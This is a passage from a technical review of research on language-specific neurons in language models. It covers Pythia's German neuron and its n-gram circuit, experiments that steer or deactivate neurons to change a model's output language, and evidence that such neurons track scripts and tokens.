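Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) examined the German neuron in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. Two of them, Gurnee and Nanda, had also worked on the earlier study, so this is a continuation rather than an independent check. They used the same parliamentary source but only its German and English text. For every neuron, they collected 10,000 activations in each language, fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 of the 20,000 and tested it on the rest. The best neuron was number 669 in layer 3, the fourth of the model's six layers counting from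 zero. Its probe had an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 for a probe that labelled everything German on such a balanced set.

The probe compares German only with English, so it can't show whether the neuron is specific to German. The neuron might also fire on Dutch, or on anything that isn't English.

The score does suggest that the neuron uses context from the surrounding words. A neuron that responded only to the current token would treat a comma, a digit or a shared word piece the same way in both languages. If it stayed off on all of these, the probe would miss them in German text, but an F1 of 0.97 means that it misses at most about 6% of German tokens. Shared tokens probably make up more than that in ordinary text.

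To measure what the neuron contributes, Quirke and colleagues fixed its activation at its average on English text. They used this average instead of zero because later parts of the model may rely on the neuron's usual level, and the English average preserves that level while removing the signal that the text is German. This raised the fully trained model's loss on German text by over 10%, a large effect for one of 12,288 neurons. If the loss had been 3, for example, a rise to 3.3 would have increased perplexity from 20 to 27.

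### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron can change a prediction directly or indirectly. The vector it writes to the residual stream persists to the final layer, where it directly raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens. Later layers also read the vector and compute something different because of it, which is the neuron's indirect effect.

To separate the two, Quirke and colleagues ran the model twice and copied activations from one run into the other. Let $n$ be the neuron's normal activation, $n'$ its English average, and $c(n)$ the activations of everything in later layers when the neuron is at $n$. With $L$ for the loss,

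$$\text{direct} = L(n', c(n)) - L(n, c(n))$$

$$\text{indirect} = L(n, c(n')) - L(n, c(n))$$

To measure the direct effect, they deactivated the neuron but gave the later layers the activations from a normal run. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron on but gave the later layers the activations from a run with it deactivated. Both effects were large on German text.

The neuron's direct effect is the amount by which it raises or lowers each token's score, calculated by multiplying the vector the neuron writes by the matrix that produces the final scores. Quirke and colleagues calculated this for the 200 most frequent tokens in German and in English. They excluded tokens without letters and tokens frequent in both languages, which left 188 per language. The neuron strongly raised the scores of the German tokens and had almost no effect on the English ones. Because the calculation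 uses only the model's weights, the neuron raises the scores of the same common German tokens whatever the sentence is about.

For the indirect effect, they searched German text for three-token sequences (trigrams) whose last token the model predicted well with the neuron and badly without it, and where more of the damage to the prediction was indirect than direct. They then placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens and kept the trigrams that still showed the effect. As an invented example, suppose the tokenizer splits *Vorschlag* ("proposal") into *Vor*, *sch* and *lag*. The test would check whether the model predicts *lag* after 20 random common tokens followed by *Vor* and *sch*, and whether it still does so without neuron 669.

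Deactivating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the 189 trigrams in the final set, almost entirely through the indirect effect. Quirke and colleagues conclude that neurons in later layers recognize the start of a German sequence and complete it, but only when neuron 669 is active. They call this combination a contextual n-gram circuit. They also note that these n-grams do not correspond to single neurons, so a search for the neuron that completes *Vorschlag* would probably fail. This fits the view that single neurons are the wrong unit to study, although neuron 669, at the centre of the circuit, is a clear case for studying them.

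Quirke and colleagues chose these trigrams because the neuron mattered for predicting them, so the doubled loss may not be typical of German trigrams. They make no claim about n-grams in general, and they can't say whether the neuron takes part in other circuits.

This neuron fits both main views. It promotes common German tokens, as the token-statistics view would predict, and later computation relies on it, as language routing requires. The neuron affected the trigrams even in random prompts with no grammar or topic, so a handful of frequent German tokens seems to be enough to activate it. It may therefore respond to token statistics and still pass on a language signal. It is still unclear whether that signal determines which language the model writes in, because both studies measured the loss on existing text rather than on text the model had generated.

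Later work on GPT-2 Small suggests how a neuron could collect such evidence. According to *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), some attention heads spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on content, so together they provide a roughly linear summary of the surrounding text. First-layer neurons take this summary as input, and one of them distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. These varieties share nearly all their vocabulary and grammar, so the neuron presumably adds up small clues such as the spellings *colour* and *centre*. Neuron 669 could work the same way, though Quirke and colleagues studied what the neuron does rather than how it detects German.

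### The neuron forms before the model depends on it

Around checkpoint 10, the model's loss fell quickly on both English and German, and it learned almost all of the 189 trigrams. Neuron 669 mostly formed in the same period. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. The simultaneous improvement may be partly an artefact of how EleutherAI trained the models, because it coincides with the warm-up, an early phase in which the size of the training steps gradually increases.

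The model came to depend on the neuron much later. Deactivating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by over 10% at checkpoint 100. Before checkpoint 30, the model could already predict the trigrams, but deactivating the neuron made almost no difference to those predictions. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, a circuit that forms during training from parts that already work separately.

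This order partly matches how Pythia models learn in general. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that they learn the frequencies of single tokens before those of two-token sequences. A neuron that makes common German tokens more likely would be useful at that early stage, before any later neuron depended on it.

The reason the dependence developed is less clear. The loss on the trigrams barely improved after checkpoint 10, so the dependence did not noticeably help the model predict them. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it reduces interference, though they did not test this. The model packs many n-grams into few neurons, so unrelated text can partly activate the wrong neuron, and requiring the text to be German would suppress many of these false activations. If they are right, the improvement should appear mainly on non-German text, which the trigram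 set does not contain.

A similar rearrangement occurs in a larger Pythia model, in a circuit unrelated to differences between languages. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that Pythia-1B learns subject-verb agreement early, but that the circuit behind it keeps changing. The circuit comes to use fewer neurons, and a different attention head begins to carry the subject's number to the verb.

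### Most accurate neurons had little effect

Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons, about 2% of those in the model, that could tell German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them formed around checkpoint 10 and lost their accuracy by checkpoint 15. Quirke and colleagues also deactivated the 229 one at a time at successive checkpoints, and for most of them this had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. A few neurons besides neuron 669 lasted and gradually became important, but none became as important as it did.

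So a neuron's activation can identify a language accurately even when the model makes little use of that neuron. This is a problem for any method that selects neurons by their activations alone, because neuron 669 would have scored highly on a probe at checkpoint 13 even though the model hardly depended on it.

The alternative explanation is redundancy. If dozens of neurons carry the same information, removing one has little effect because the others compensate. Duplicates are common in at least some models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes many near-identical neurons that fire on the same word. Redundancy could also explain the timeline, since the model might have used many German neurons early on and come to depend on neuron 669 as the others disappeared. But most of the others had lost their accuracy by checkpoint 15, and deactivating neuron 669 still worsened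 performance by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, which counts against redundancy as the whole explanation. Deactivating all the accurate neurons together at an early checkpoint would be a better test.

### Evidence from other models

These findings all come from one neuron in one of the smallest models of a 2023 series, and Quirke and colleagues call for work on other neurons, model sizes and families. Later studies are relevant to parts of the result but do not repeat the full analysis.

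Neurons of this general kind appear across training runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares five GPT2-medium models trained from different random starting points and searches for neurons that fire on the same inputs in all of them. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model have a close match in the others. They include neurons for particular kinds of text, many of which always fire on text that isn't English. The comparison doesn't show that later neurons depend on these detectors the way the trigrams depend on neuron 669.

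*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers asked it for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answers. Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished one language from the rest. They occurred at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers, and some contributed a good deal. The strongest Arabic neuron's estimated contribution averaged 9.4% on Arabic prompts and 0.01% on the others. But the researchers found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself, and they suggest that many of these neurons have narrower functions, such as producing one part of speech in one language.

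Some of these neurons may detect a single word rather than a language. Each language had only six prompts, all with nearly the same wording, so a neuron that responded to one word of the prompt could identify the language perfectly. According to its automatically generated description, one first-layer neuron with a perfect score for English fires on tokens corresponding to "Answer", a word in the English prompts. A first-layer neuron with a perfect score for German fires on "Ant", presumably the start of *Antwort*, the German for "answer".

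## The case that these neurons control which language a model uses

Neuron 669 affected how well a model predicted existing German text. To argue that such neurons control which language a model uses, researchers have to change them while the model generates text and see which language it writes in. They usually change hundreds or thousands of neurons at once.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural FOXP2*, state the claim in its strongest form. They hypothesize that a model contains a small set of units, and that changing these units predictably changes the output language while preserving the meaning. On their account, a model trained mostly on English still has its other languages, in a suppressed state, so the right change would make it answer in Hindi by default without retraining. (Their own units are sparse features rather than neurons.)

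If these neurons control which language a model uses, deactivating one language's neurons should make the model worse at that language but not at others. Forcing them to activate should change the language of the output but not its content.

### Deactivating one language at a time

Tang and colleagues tested the first prediction with the neurons that LAPE selects. These make up 1% of the model's neurons for all the languages together, so in LLaMA-2 70B each language other than English accounts for only 0.2 to 0.3%. Deactivating one language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language in LLaMA-2, BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. BLOOM learned from a much more balanced mix of languages than LLaMA-2 did, so the pattern doesn't depend on English dominating the training data.

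To test the text that the model writes, they then translated open-ended questions into six languages, gave them to LLaMA-2 70B and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. The last column of the table gives the score after deactivating the neurons of whichever other language lowered it most.

| Language of the questions | No change | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Most harmful other neurons off |
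|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

On average, deactivating a language's own neurons lowered scores for written answers in that language by 1.4 points, and deactivating another language's neurons lowered them by 0.6. Deactivating random neurons made almost no difference. The effect on written answers is therefore specific to the language, but less clearly so than the effect on perplexity.

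Deactivating Spanish neurons worsened French answers almost as much as deactivating French ones. This could still fit the control view if related languages share neurons, since LAPE allows one neuron to count for both, but the neurons would then control something broader than a single language. Shared neurons between related languages don't explain the results for Vietnamese, which is unrelated to French and Spanish but also uses Latin letters. Deactivating Vietnamese neurons still lowered the scores for French and Spanish answers by about a point each.

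When asked in Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest, the normal model answered in Simplified Chinese, the language variety Tang and colleagues had used to select the neurons. With those neurons turned off, it gave much the same answer in Traditional characters, with an English sentence in the middle and Latin letters inside the name of the mountain (珠my朗ma峰). Some English would be expected if the neurons control which language the model uses. But most of the answer was still Chinese, so the model seems to have lost Simplified characters more than it lost the language. This is a single example, which Tang and colleagues present as a sign of severe damage to Simplified Chinese in particular.

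### Bringing replies back to the language of the question

LLaMA-2 often replies in a different language from the question, typically English. Tang and colleagues suspected that the neurons for the expected language were not active enough in these cases. They raised the activation of each of these neurons to its average on text in that language and had the model answer again. The table gives the share of replies in the expected language and GPT-4's score for their content.

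| Language | Right language, normal | Right language, steered | Content, normal | Content, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 99% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| French | 73% | 90% | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% | 93% | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% | 97% | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% | 99% | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.91 |

The average share of replies in the question's language rose from 70% to 96%, and content scores fell only in Vietnamese. So steering at this strength does not damage the text the way deactivation does. The content scores need some care, though, because 60% of the replies to Indonesian questions were not in Indonesian before steering, yet the unsteered replies scored nearly as well as the steered ones. Either GPT-4's scores depended little on the language of the reply, or the model's English replies were good enough to make up for being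 in English.

This test is also fairly easy, because the question was already in the target language and the neurons only had to reinforce it. In a harder test, Tang and colleagues asked the model in Spanish how to improve time management, deactivated the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones. The model gave sensible advice in fluent Chinese, except for the first word, the English "Time". It still answered the question after the language changed, as the strong claim requires, but they give only this example.

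### Forcing a language with no prompt

Kojima and colleagues removed the prompt so that nothing in the input favoured any language. They gave the model only the marker that begins every text and had it generate 100 texts by random sampling. While it generated them, they held each of 2,000 neurons at its median output on texts in the target language. These were the 1,000 neurons whose outputs were best at ranking that language's texts above the rest, and the 1,000 whose outputs were worst. They scored each generated text with fastText, an automatic language classifier, and counted it as a success if its score for the target language was above 0.5.

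The table gives the average share of texts in the target language over English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

| Model | No change | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

In the two smaller models, the neurons nearly determine the language. The Llama-2 result is much weaker, and its average is inflated because the model already wrote 83% of its texts in English. For the other five languages, the average share rose from about 1% to 25%. Chinese reached 50%, but French reached only 7% and Japanese 10%.

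Two differences between the models may explain this. The intervention changed 2,000 neurons in each model, which is 0.9% of the total in XGLM-564M and 0.45% in BLOOM-1.7B, but only 0.15% in Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 also learned almost entirely from English. Each of the other five languages made up 0.1 or 0.2% of its training data, compared with 4 to 8% in XGLM. With no prompt, the intervention had to overcome Llama-2's strong tendency to write English.

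The bottom-ranked neurons can strongly affect which language a model uses, even though they respond least to the target language. In BLOOM-1.7B, fixing the top 1,000 Chinese neurons left Chinese at 1% of texts, below the 6% without any change, while fixing the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89%. For French in XGLM, fixing the top neurons gave 86% and fixing the bottom ones gave 7%. In Llama-2, fixing both groups raised the average by 21 percentage points, although the separate gains add up to only 7. Kojima and colleagues confirmed that the bottom neurons tend to have negative outputs on the target language. Fixing them at those negative values probably suppresses something that other languages need, so changing the language seems to require suppressing one language as well as promoting another. The DLN results for English neurons with negative means also suggest this.

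A language classifier measures little about quality, though. The Spanish sample that Kojima and colleagues print from XGLM is a repeating list of South American countries. The classifier also accepted 86% of BLOOM's German texts and 97% of its Japanese texts, although neither language is among BLOOM's listed training languages. Kojima and colleagues suggest that a little German and Japanese got into the training data unnoticed. It is just as likely that the classifier accepted poor text, since a few Japanese characters are enough to rule out the other five languages.

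The share of target-language text generally grew as more neurons were fixed, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond that, the quality of the text fell, and eventually the sentences broke down and the classifier no longer recognized the language. Fixing neurons can therefore increase the share of target-language text without damaging its quality, but only up to a point.

### When the prompt sets a task

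Kojima and colleagues also wanted a test in which they could check the content of the output, so they asked the models to translate an English sentence "into a target language", without naming one. Without intervention, Llama-2 7B usually repeated the English sentence. When they fixed the neurons of one language, it wrote in that language in 58 to 77% of cases on the FLORES-200 test set, compared with 0 to 4% otherwise. The BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 2.6 to 17.7 for German and from 1.0 to 11.5 for Chinese.

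Llama-2 therefore had the weakest result on an empty prompt but the strongest result here. XGLM and BLOOM sometimes changed language too, in up to 56% of cases, but their BLEU scores hardly moved. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German neurons were held at fixed values, and BLOOM wrote unrelated text or repeated the English. The likely reason is that Llama-2 could already translate from such a prompt and lacked only the choice of language, while the smaller models also lacked the ability to translate. This is some of the best evidence for the control view, because the neurons supplied the one missing piece of information and the rest of the model used it correctly.

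Fixing these neurons has much less effect when the prompt names the target language. When asked to translate into German, Llama-2 7B did so 96% of the time, and fixing its Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese neurons produced those languages in at most 3% of cases. When asked for Japanese, it gave Japanese every time, and fixing the German, Spanish or French neurons had almost no effect. Kojima and colleagues suggest that naming a language activates that language's own neurons, which offset the fixed ones.

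In the one large exception, the prompt asked for Japanese, and fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese in 96% of cases and raised BLEU against the Chinese reference from 1.3 to 14.9. If the instruction to write Japanese works partly through neurons that Japanese shares with Chinese in this model, it would counteract the Chinese neurons less than it counteracts the Spanish ones.

When the prompt already named the language, forcing that language's neurons made the translations worse. BLEU fell from 32.8 to 24.4 for German and from 24.3 to 19.7 for Japanese. A neuron fixed at its median can no longer vary from token to token, and the drop suggests that this variation carries information the translation needs.

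### Language arithmetics

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, tried to keep that variation. They selected neurons with LAPE for 21 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Maltese and Tibetan. Instead of replacing an activation, they added to it. If $b_i$ is neuron $i$'s average activation in the target language, they changed its activation on every token to

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

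They multiplied the activations of the source language's neurons by zero, which is ordinary deactivation.

For the test, they translated six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", into all 21 languages. They put each question to Llama 3.1 8B without specifying an answer language and tried to make the model answer in a language other than the question's. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language for two sizes of neuron set. DiffMean, an established steering method, adds the difference between a neuron's average activation in the target language and its average over the other 20.

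| Method | Target on, top 1% | Target on, top 5% | Source off and target on, top 1% | Source off and target on, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the average | 30.5% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| DiffMean | 28.5% | 37.5% | 40.5% | 51.2% |
| Replacing with the average | 23.1% | 32.8% | 35.7% | 42.8% |

Addition did best throughout, and deactivating the source language's neurons improved every method by about 10 to 14 percentage points. This improvement fits Kojima and colleagues' explanation of why explicit instructions are powerful, since active neurons for one language seem to counteract those for another.

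Gurgurov and colleagues think that addition works best because it disrupts the model's own activations less. It could also work best because it raises the activations more. For example, if a neuron averages 0.8 on Japanese text and 0.1 on other languages, addition raises it to about 0.9 on a German question, while DiffMean and replacement both raise it to 0.8. Once the model starts to write Japanese, the neuron's own activation rises towards 0.8. Addition then brings the total to 1.6 and DiffMean to 1.5, while replacement keeps it at 0.8. The three methods rank in the same order by strength as they do in the table. Testing them at equal strength would separate the two explanations.

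Success rates varied widely by language. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were relatively easy to force, while languages that probably had little training data were harder. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this to weaker or less distinct representations of those languages. They also acknowledge that the fluency of the forced answers needs more study, since fastText again identified only their language.

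Their examples show that more than the spelling changes. When asked in Russian where it was from, the model answered in German that it came from Germany. When asked its name in French, it gave a Korean name in Korean. Both answers fit the questions, which suggests that forcing doesn't merely produce frequent words. But the neurons may also promote whatever usually appears in German or Korean text, including the names of places and people. Neither question has a correct answer, so the examples can't show whether the content would otherwise have stayed the same.

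Gurgurov and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B 70 questions in English while deactivating the neurons of one widely used language after another. Without the English neurons, the model gave some answers in Spanish, French or Russian. Without the French neurons as well, the answers shifted mainly to Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. Removing the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons left answers in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and removing the German, Russian and Arabic neurons led to answers in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. The researchers call these fallback languages and suggest that the model has an internal order of preference. The order was slightly different in Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model.

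Setting the neurons to zero, the usual form of deactivation, did not produce these results, so Gurgurov and colleagues set them to −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. At −1, well below the activation function's minimum of about −0.28, an English neuron writes its vector in reverse and more strongly than it could in normal use. This pushes the model away from English rather than just removing a signal for it. Some answers were still in English. LAPE finds few English neurons and misses those that signal English through negative activations, so much of the signal for English probably lay outside the set it found.

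### Turning the neurons up

In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of raising the activations, using 18 languages, including Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3. Their main result is a success rate above 90% in steering towards the target language. This is not directly comparable with the 55% in *Language Arithmetics*, because the two figures measure different things.

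Their score uses incomplete factual sentences, such as one that ends just before the name of the country whose capital is Dublin. For each sentence they compare the probabilities of the same answer in two languages:

$$\delta = \log p(\text{answer in target language}) - \log p(\text{answer in source language})$$

A sentence counts as a success if amplifying the target language's neurons raises $\delta$ at all. For example, if the English answer starts at a probability of 60% and amplification raises the Chinese answer from one in a million to two in a million, the sentence counts as a success even though the model would still write English. An intervention unrelated to language would probably also raise $\delta$ about half the time, so the baseline is closer to 50% than to zero.

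Fixing each neuron's activation at its highest average on any sentence in the target language gave a success rate of 92%, and fixing it at the median of those averages gave 91%. The success rate for steering between Indonesian and Malay stayed close to 50% in most models. Rahmanisa and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two languages, which makes them hard for the model to tell apart.

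The control view also predicts that lowering the neurons' activations should make their language less likely. This usually happened when Rahmanisa and colleagues steered from Indonesian and set the target language's neurons to their 10th percentile, which reduced the success rate to between 10 and 18%. Setting them to zero, the usual method of deactivation, gave an average success rate of about 41%, and for English it made the English answer relatively more likely in 84 to 100% of cases. The activation functions in these models return slightly negative values for weak inputs, so a neuron that is inactive on Indonesian text may sit a little below zero, and setting it to zero would raise its activation slightly. If so, zero is a poor definition of "off" for some neurons, which would also help explain why zeroing had so little effect in the fallback experiment.

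Translation shows more directly how amplification affects a model's output. When the prompt did not name the target language, SeaLLMs-v3 7B scored below 1 BLEU in most languages. Amplifying the target language's neurons raised its score from 0.3 to 25.0 in French and from 0.5 to 26.9 in Indonesian. Naming the language in the prompt, without amplification, gave 30.5 and 30.0, so amplification achieved most of the same improvement. It had much less effect in other cases. Gemma 2 9B gained 4 points in French, compared with a score of 41.9 when the prompt named the language, and scores for Quechua and Tamil stayed close to zero in every model.

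When the prompt did name the language, amplification helped little and often lowered scores. In Gemma 2 9B, scores fell in 12 of 16 languages, by as much as 6 points in Turkish, though Swahili gained 2.7. Amplifying a language's own neurons slightly lowered perplexity in most languages, but amplifying another language's neurons usually raised it. On reasoning and knowledge tests, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by about a point at most, and amplifying those of other languages generally lowered it.

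### Preventing unwanted switches

A more practical test is whether changing neurons can stop a model from switching to the wrong language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) studies an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that often switches to English. When prompted in 14 other languages, the model wrote only 36% of its lines in the language of the prompt.

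They selected neurons without using LAPE. For each unwanted switch, they found the first token in the wrong language and measured how much each neuron raised that token's log-probability. They then repeated the measurement in a copy of the model that had been through multilingual instruction training and almost never switched, and chose the neurons whose contribution had dropped the most. Fixing 100 of these neurons at zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%. Hindi rose from 16% to 83% and German from 23% to 81%, while Korean reached only 40% and Japanese 50%.

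The result depended on which neurons were fixed. Fixing the 100 neurons that appeared most often among the top contributors had no effect on the average, and fixing those with the largest total contribution gave 67%. Nie and colleagues argue that the comparison with the multilingual copy leaves out neurons needed for general competence. The side effects were small. The perplexity of the generated text, measured with a separate model, fell from 25.8 to 21.8, which suggests slightly better fluency. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a reasoning test and by 0.2 on sentiment classification. The neurons also worked on prompts from a different source, where accuracy rose from 40% to 74%, so their effect was not limited to the examples used to select them. Nie and colleagues consider the result on par with multilingual training for most languages. Their figures support this for Portuguese, Italian and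 perhaps Spanish, but the multilingual copy averaged 98%.

*SASFT* (2025) reports a similar pattern in sparse features, where the value of a Chinese feature rises over the tokens before an unexpected switch to Chinese. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tests the effect of removing such features by measuring the share of replies that contain an unwanted language.

The 100 neurons are good evidence that a few units can determine the language of a reply, but only weak evidence for language routing. Nie and colleagues chose neurons that raised the probability of a particular unwanted token, usually an English one. A neuron could do this simply by promoting English words.

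### A switch or a push towards certain tokens

The same doubt applies to most of the experiments above. When a model's output changes from English to Spanish, the forced neurons may have set an internal signal that determines the output language in the rest of the model. Or they may have raised the scores of common Spanish tokens enough for one to be selected. Once a Spanish word is in the context, the model would tend to continue in Spanish even without such a signal.

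In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues left all the neurons alone and replaced only the first wrong-language token with the token that the multilingual copy would have written. Over the same 14 languages, the share of correct lines rose from 36% to 71%, not far below the 78% from fixing 100 neurons. Much of a reply's language therefore depends on one token, so an intervention could change the language of a whole reply by acting briefly at the right position, without acting throughout the text.

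Saha and colleagues' measure of control doesn't separate the two possibilities either. It adds up the probabilities of all target-language tokens over the first three output steps and subtracts the same sum for English, so a unit that only promotes Hindi tokens would score well. The researchers do call for checks with transliterated text, which would at least rule out units that only promote Devanagari.

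The results with explicit prompts are hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons act as a simple switch. If the Spanish neurons alone set the language, fixing their activations should have produced Spanish even when the prompt asked for German. The results look more like a competition in which each language's neurons and the words already in the context all influence the output language, but none controls it alone. That would explain why deactivating the source language's neurons helps, why the bottom-ranked neurons matter and why the neurons are most effective when the prompt leaves the language open.

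Competition is compatible with language routing, because several signals could feed into one decision. The best argument that the neurons do more than promote common words is that Llama-2 produced correct translations, such as *besteht aus drei Hauptstrukturen* ("consists of three main structures"), which require the right German words rather than frequent ones. But once the reply has its first German word, the model might produce the rest through its ordinary ability to translate. One could test this directly by writing that first word into the reply, leaving the neurons unchanged, and checking whether the translations are equally good.

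Tang and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues measured only the combined direct and indirect effects of these neurons. Separating the two, as Quirke and colleagues did for neuron 669, would help clarify how the neurons affect the output language. If the direct effect alone were enough to change the language of generated text, the neurons would mainly be promoting tokens. If the change depended on later layers, those layers would be using the neurons as a language signal.

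## The case that these neurons respond to scripts and tokens

Verma and colleagues argue that most language-specific neurons respond to a script or to frequent tokens, not to a language as such. They test this mostly by changing the model's input, whereas the steering experiments change its neurons and examine its output. If they are right, LAPE should select different neurons when the same sentences are written in a different script. It should also find neurons for languages the model never learned, as long as their writing is distinctive.

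### Japanese neurons in a Persian model

*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applies LAPE to ParsBERT, an encoder trained only on Persian, and finds neurons specific to languages the model never learned. Japanese has many in almost every layer, Hindi and Russian have a moderate number, and English, French, German and Turkish have few or none. The researchers attribute the Japanese neurons to differences in script. Japanese, Hindi and Russian each use a script that no other language in this group uses, while the other four share the Latin alphabet, so LAPE would miss neurons that respond to that alphabet.

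ParsBERT's vocabulary probably contains few Japanese characters, so much of the Japanese text may reach the model as a single placeholder for unknown characters. LAPE would then count a neuron that responds to the placeholder as a Japanese neuron. The result shows that LAPE can find neurons for a language the model hasn't learned, but not that the neurons in a multilingual model are of the same kind.

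Kojima and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and left out the embedding table and the output layer because these consist of language-specific characters and word pieces. But the first feed-forward block works on vectors that are still close to the embeddings, so a neuron there can respond to particular tokens almost as directly.

### The same sentences in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues took parallel sentences in eleven languages from FLORES+, a translation test set. They used ICU, a standard rule-based program, to romanize the nine languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, once with diacritics and once without. They then ran LAPE separately on each version of the text, kept the usual 1% of neurons, and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity. Romanization didn't change the words, their order or their meaning, so neurons tied to Hindi as a language should have stayed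 in the Hindi set.

The neurons selected for native-script text were mostly different from those selected for romanized text. The similarity between the two sets was typically below 0.3, averaging about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, it peaked at about 0.3 in the middle layers. The neurons for Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, changed much less. The sets for romanized text also had almost no similarity with the English set. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanized Hindi has a representation separate from both Devanagari Hindi and English.

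They call the native and romanized sets nearly disjoint. For two sets of equal size with Jaccard similarity $J$, the share of each set that also belongs to the other is

$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

so the averages mean that about 20% of the neurons stayed in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. Two random sets of this size would have a similarity below 0.01. "Nearly disjoint" is a fair description of the smaller model, but 40% is a sizeable minority.

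Removing the diacritics also changed which neurons were selected. The two romanized versions overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the native script, even though both use Latin letters. Tokenization can explain that difference where script can't, because a tokenizer may split *kitāba* and *kitaba* quite differently. This part of the experiment supports the token-statistics version of the view more than the script version.

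### How the comparison languages affect the result

Some of the change comes from how LAPE compares languages, not from the neurons. Romanization leaves English text unchanged, yet Verma and colleagues later work with a group of English neurons that LAPE selected in the native run but not in the romanized one. These neurons must have dropped out because the other languages had switched to Latin letters.

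A neuron that fires equally often on any Latin-script text would fire only on English and Spanish in the native run, giving it a LAPE of 0.69, low enough for selection. In the romanized run it would fire on all eleven languages, and its LAPE would rise to the maximum of 2.40, even though its response to English had not changed.

This also makes the near-zero overlap between romanized Hindi and English hard to interpret. Any neuron that responds to Latin letters in general counts as unspecific in the romanized run, so LAPE excludes much of what romanized Hindi might share with English. A fairer test would romanize only Hindi, or keep the Hindi neurons from the native run and measure how often each fires on romanized Hindi. For example, a neuron that fires on 60% of Devanagari tokens and 45% of romanized ones responds to both, but could miss the activation threshold in the romanized run.

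### Whether the models understand romanized text

A model trained on little romanized Hindi might lack neurons for it only because the model can't process it well. To check this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate native and romanized sentences into English, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The table gives some of their BERTScores, which measure how close a translation is in meaning to a human one (higher is better).

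| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, native | Romanized | Llama-3-8B, native | Romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
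| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

They take the larger models' scores as proof that the separation doesn't come from a lack of training. Russian is their strongest evidence, since Gemma-2-9B translates it almost equally well from either script. For Chinese, Urdu and Japanese, however, the two larger models' romanized scores are less than half their native-script scores. ICU also follows fixed spelling rules, so its output differs from what people type in messages, and the models have probably seen little text like it.

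The overlap also more than doubles between the two Llama models, from 0.11 to 0.25, while the romanized scores rise sharply. This is what one would expect if limited training explained part of the separation, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Shuffled words and linguistic properties

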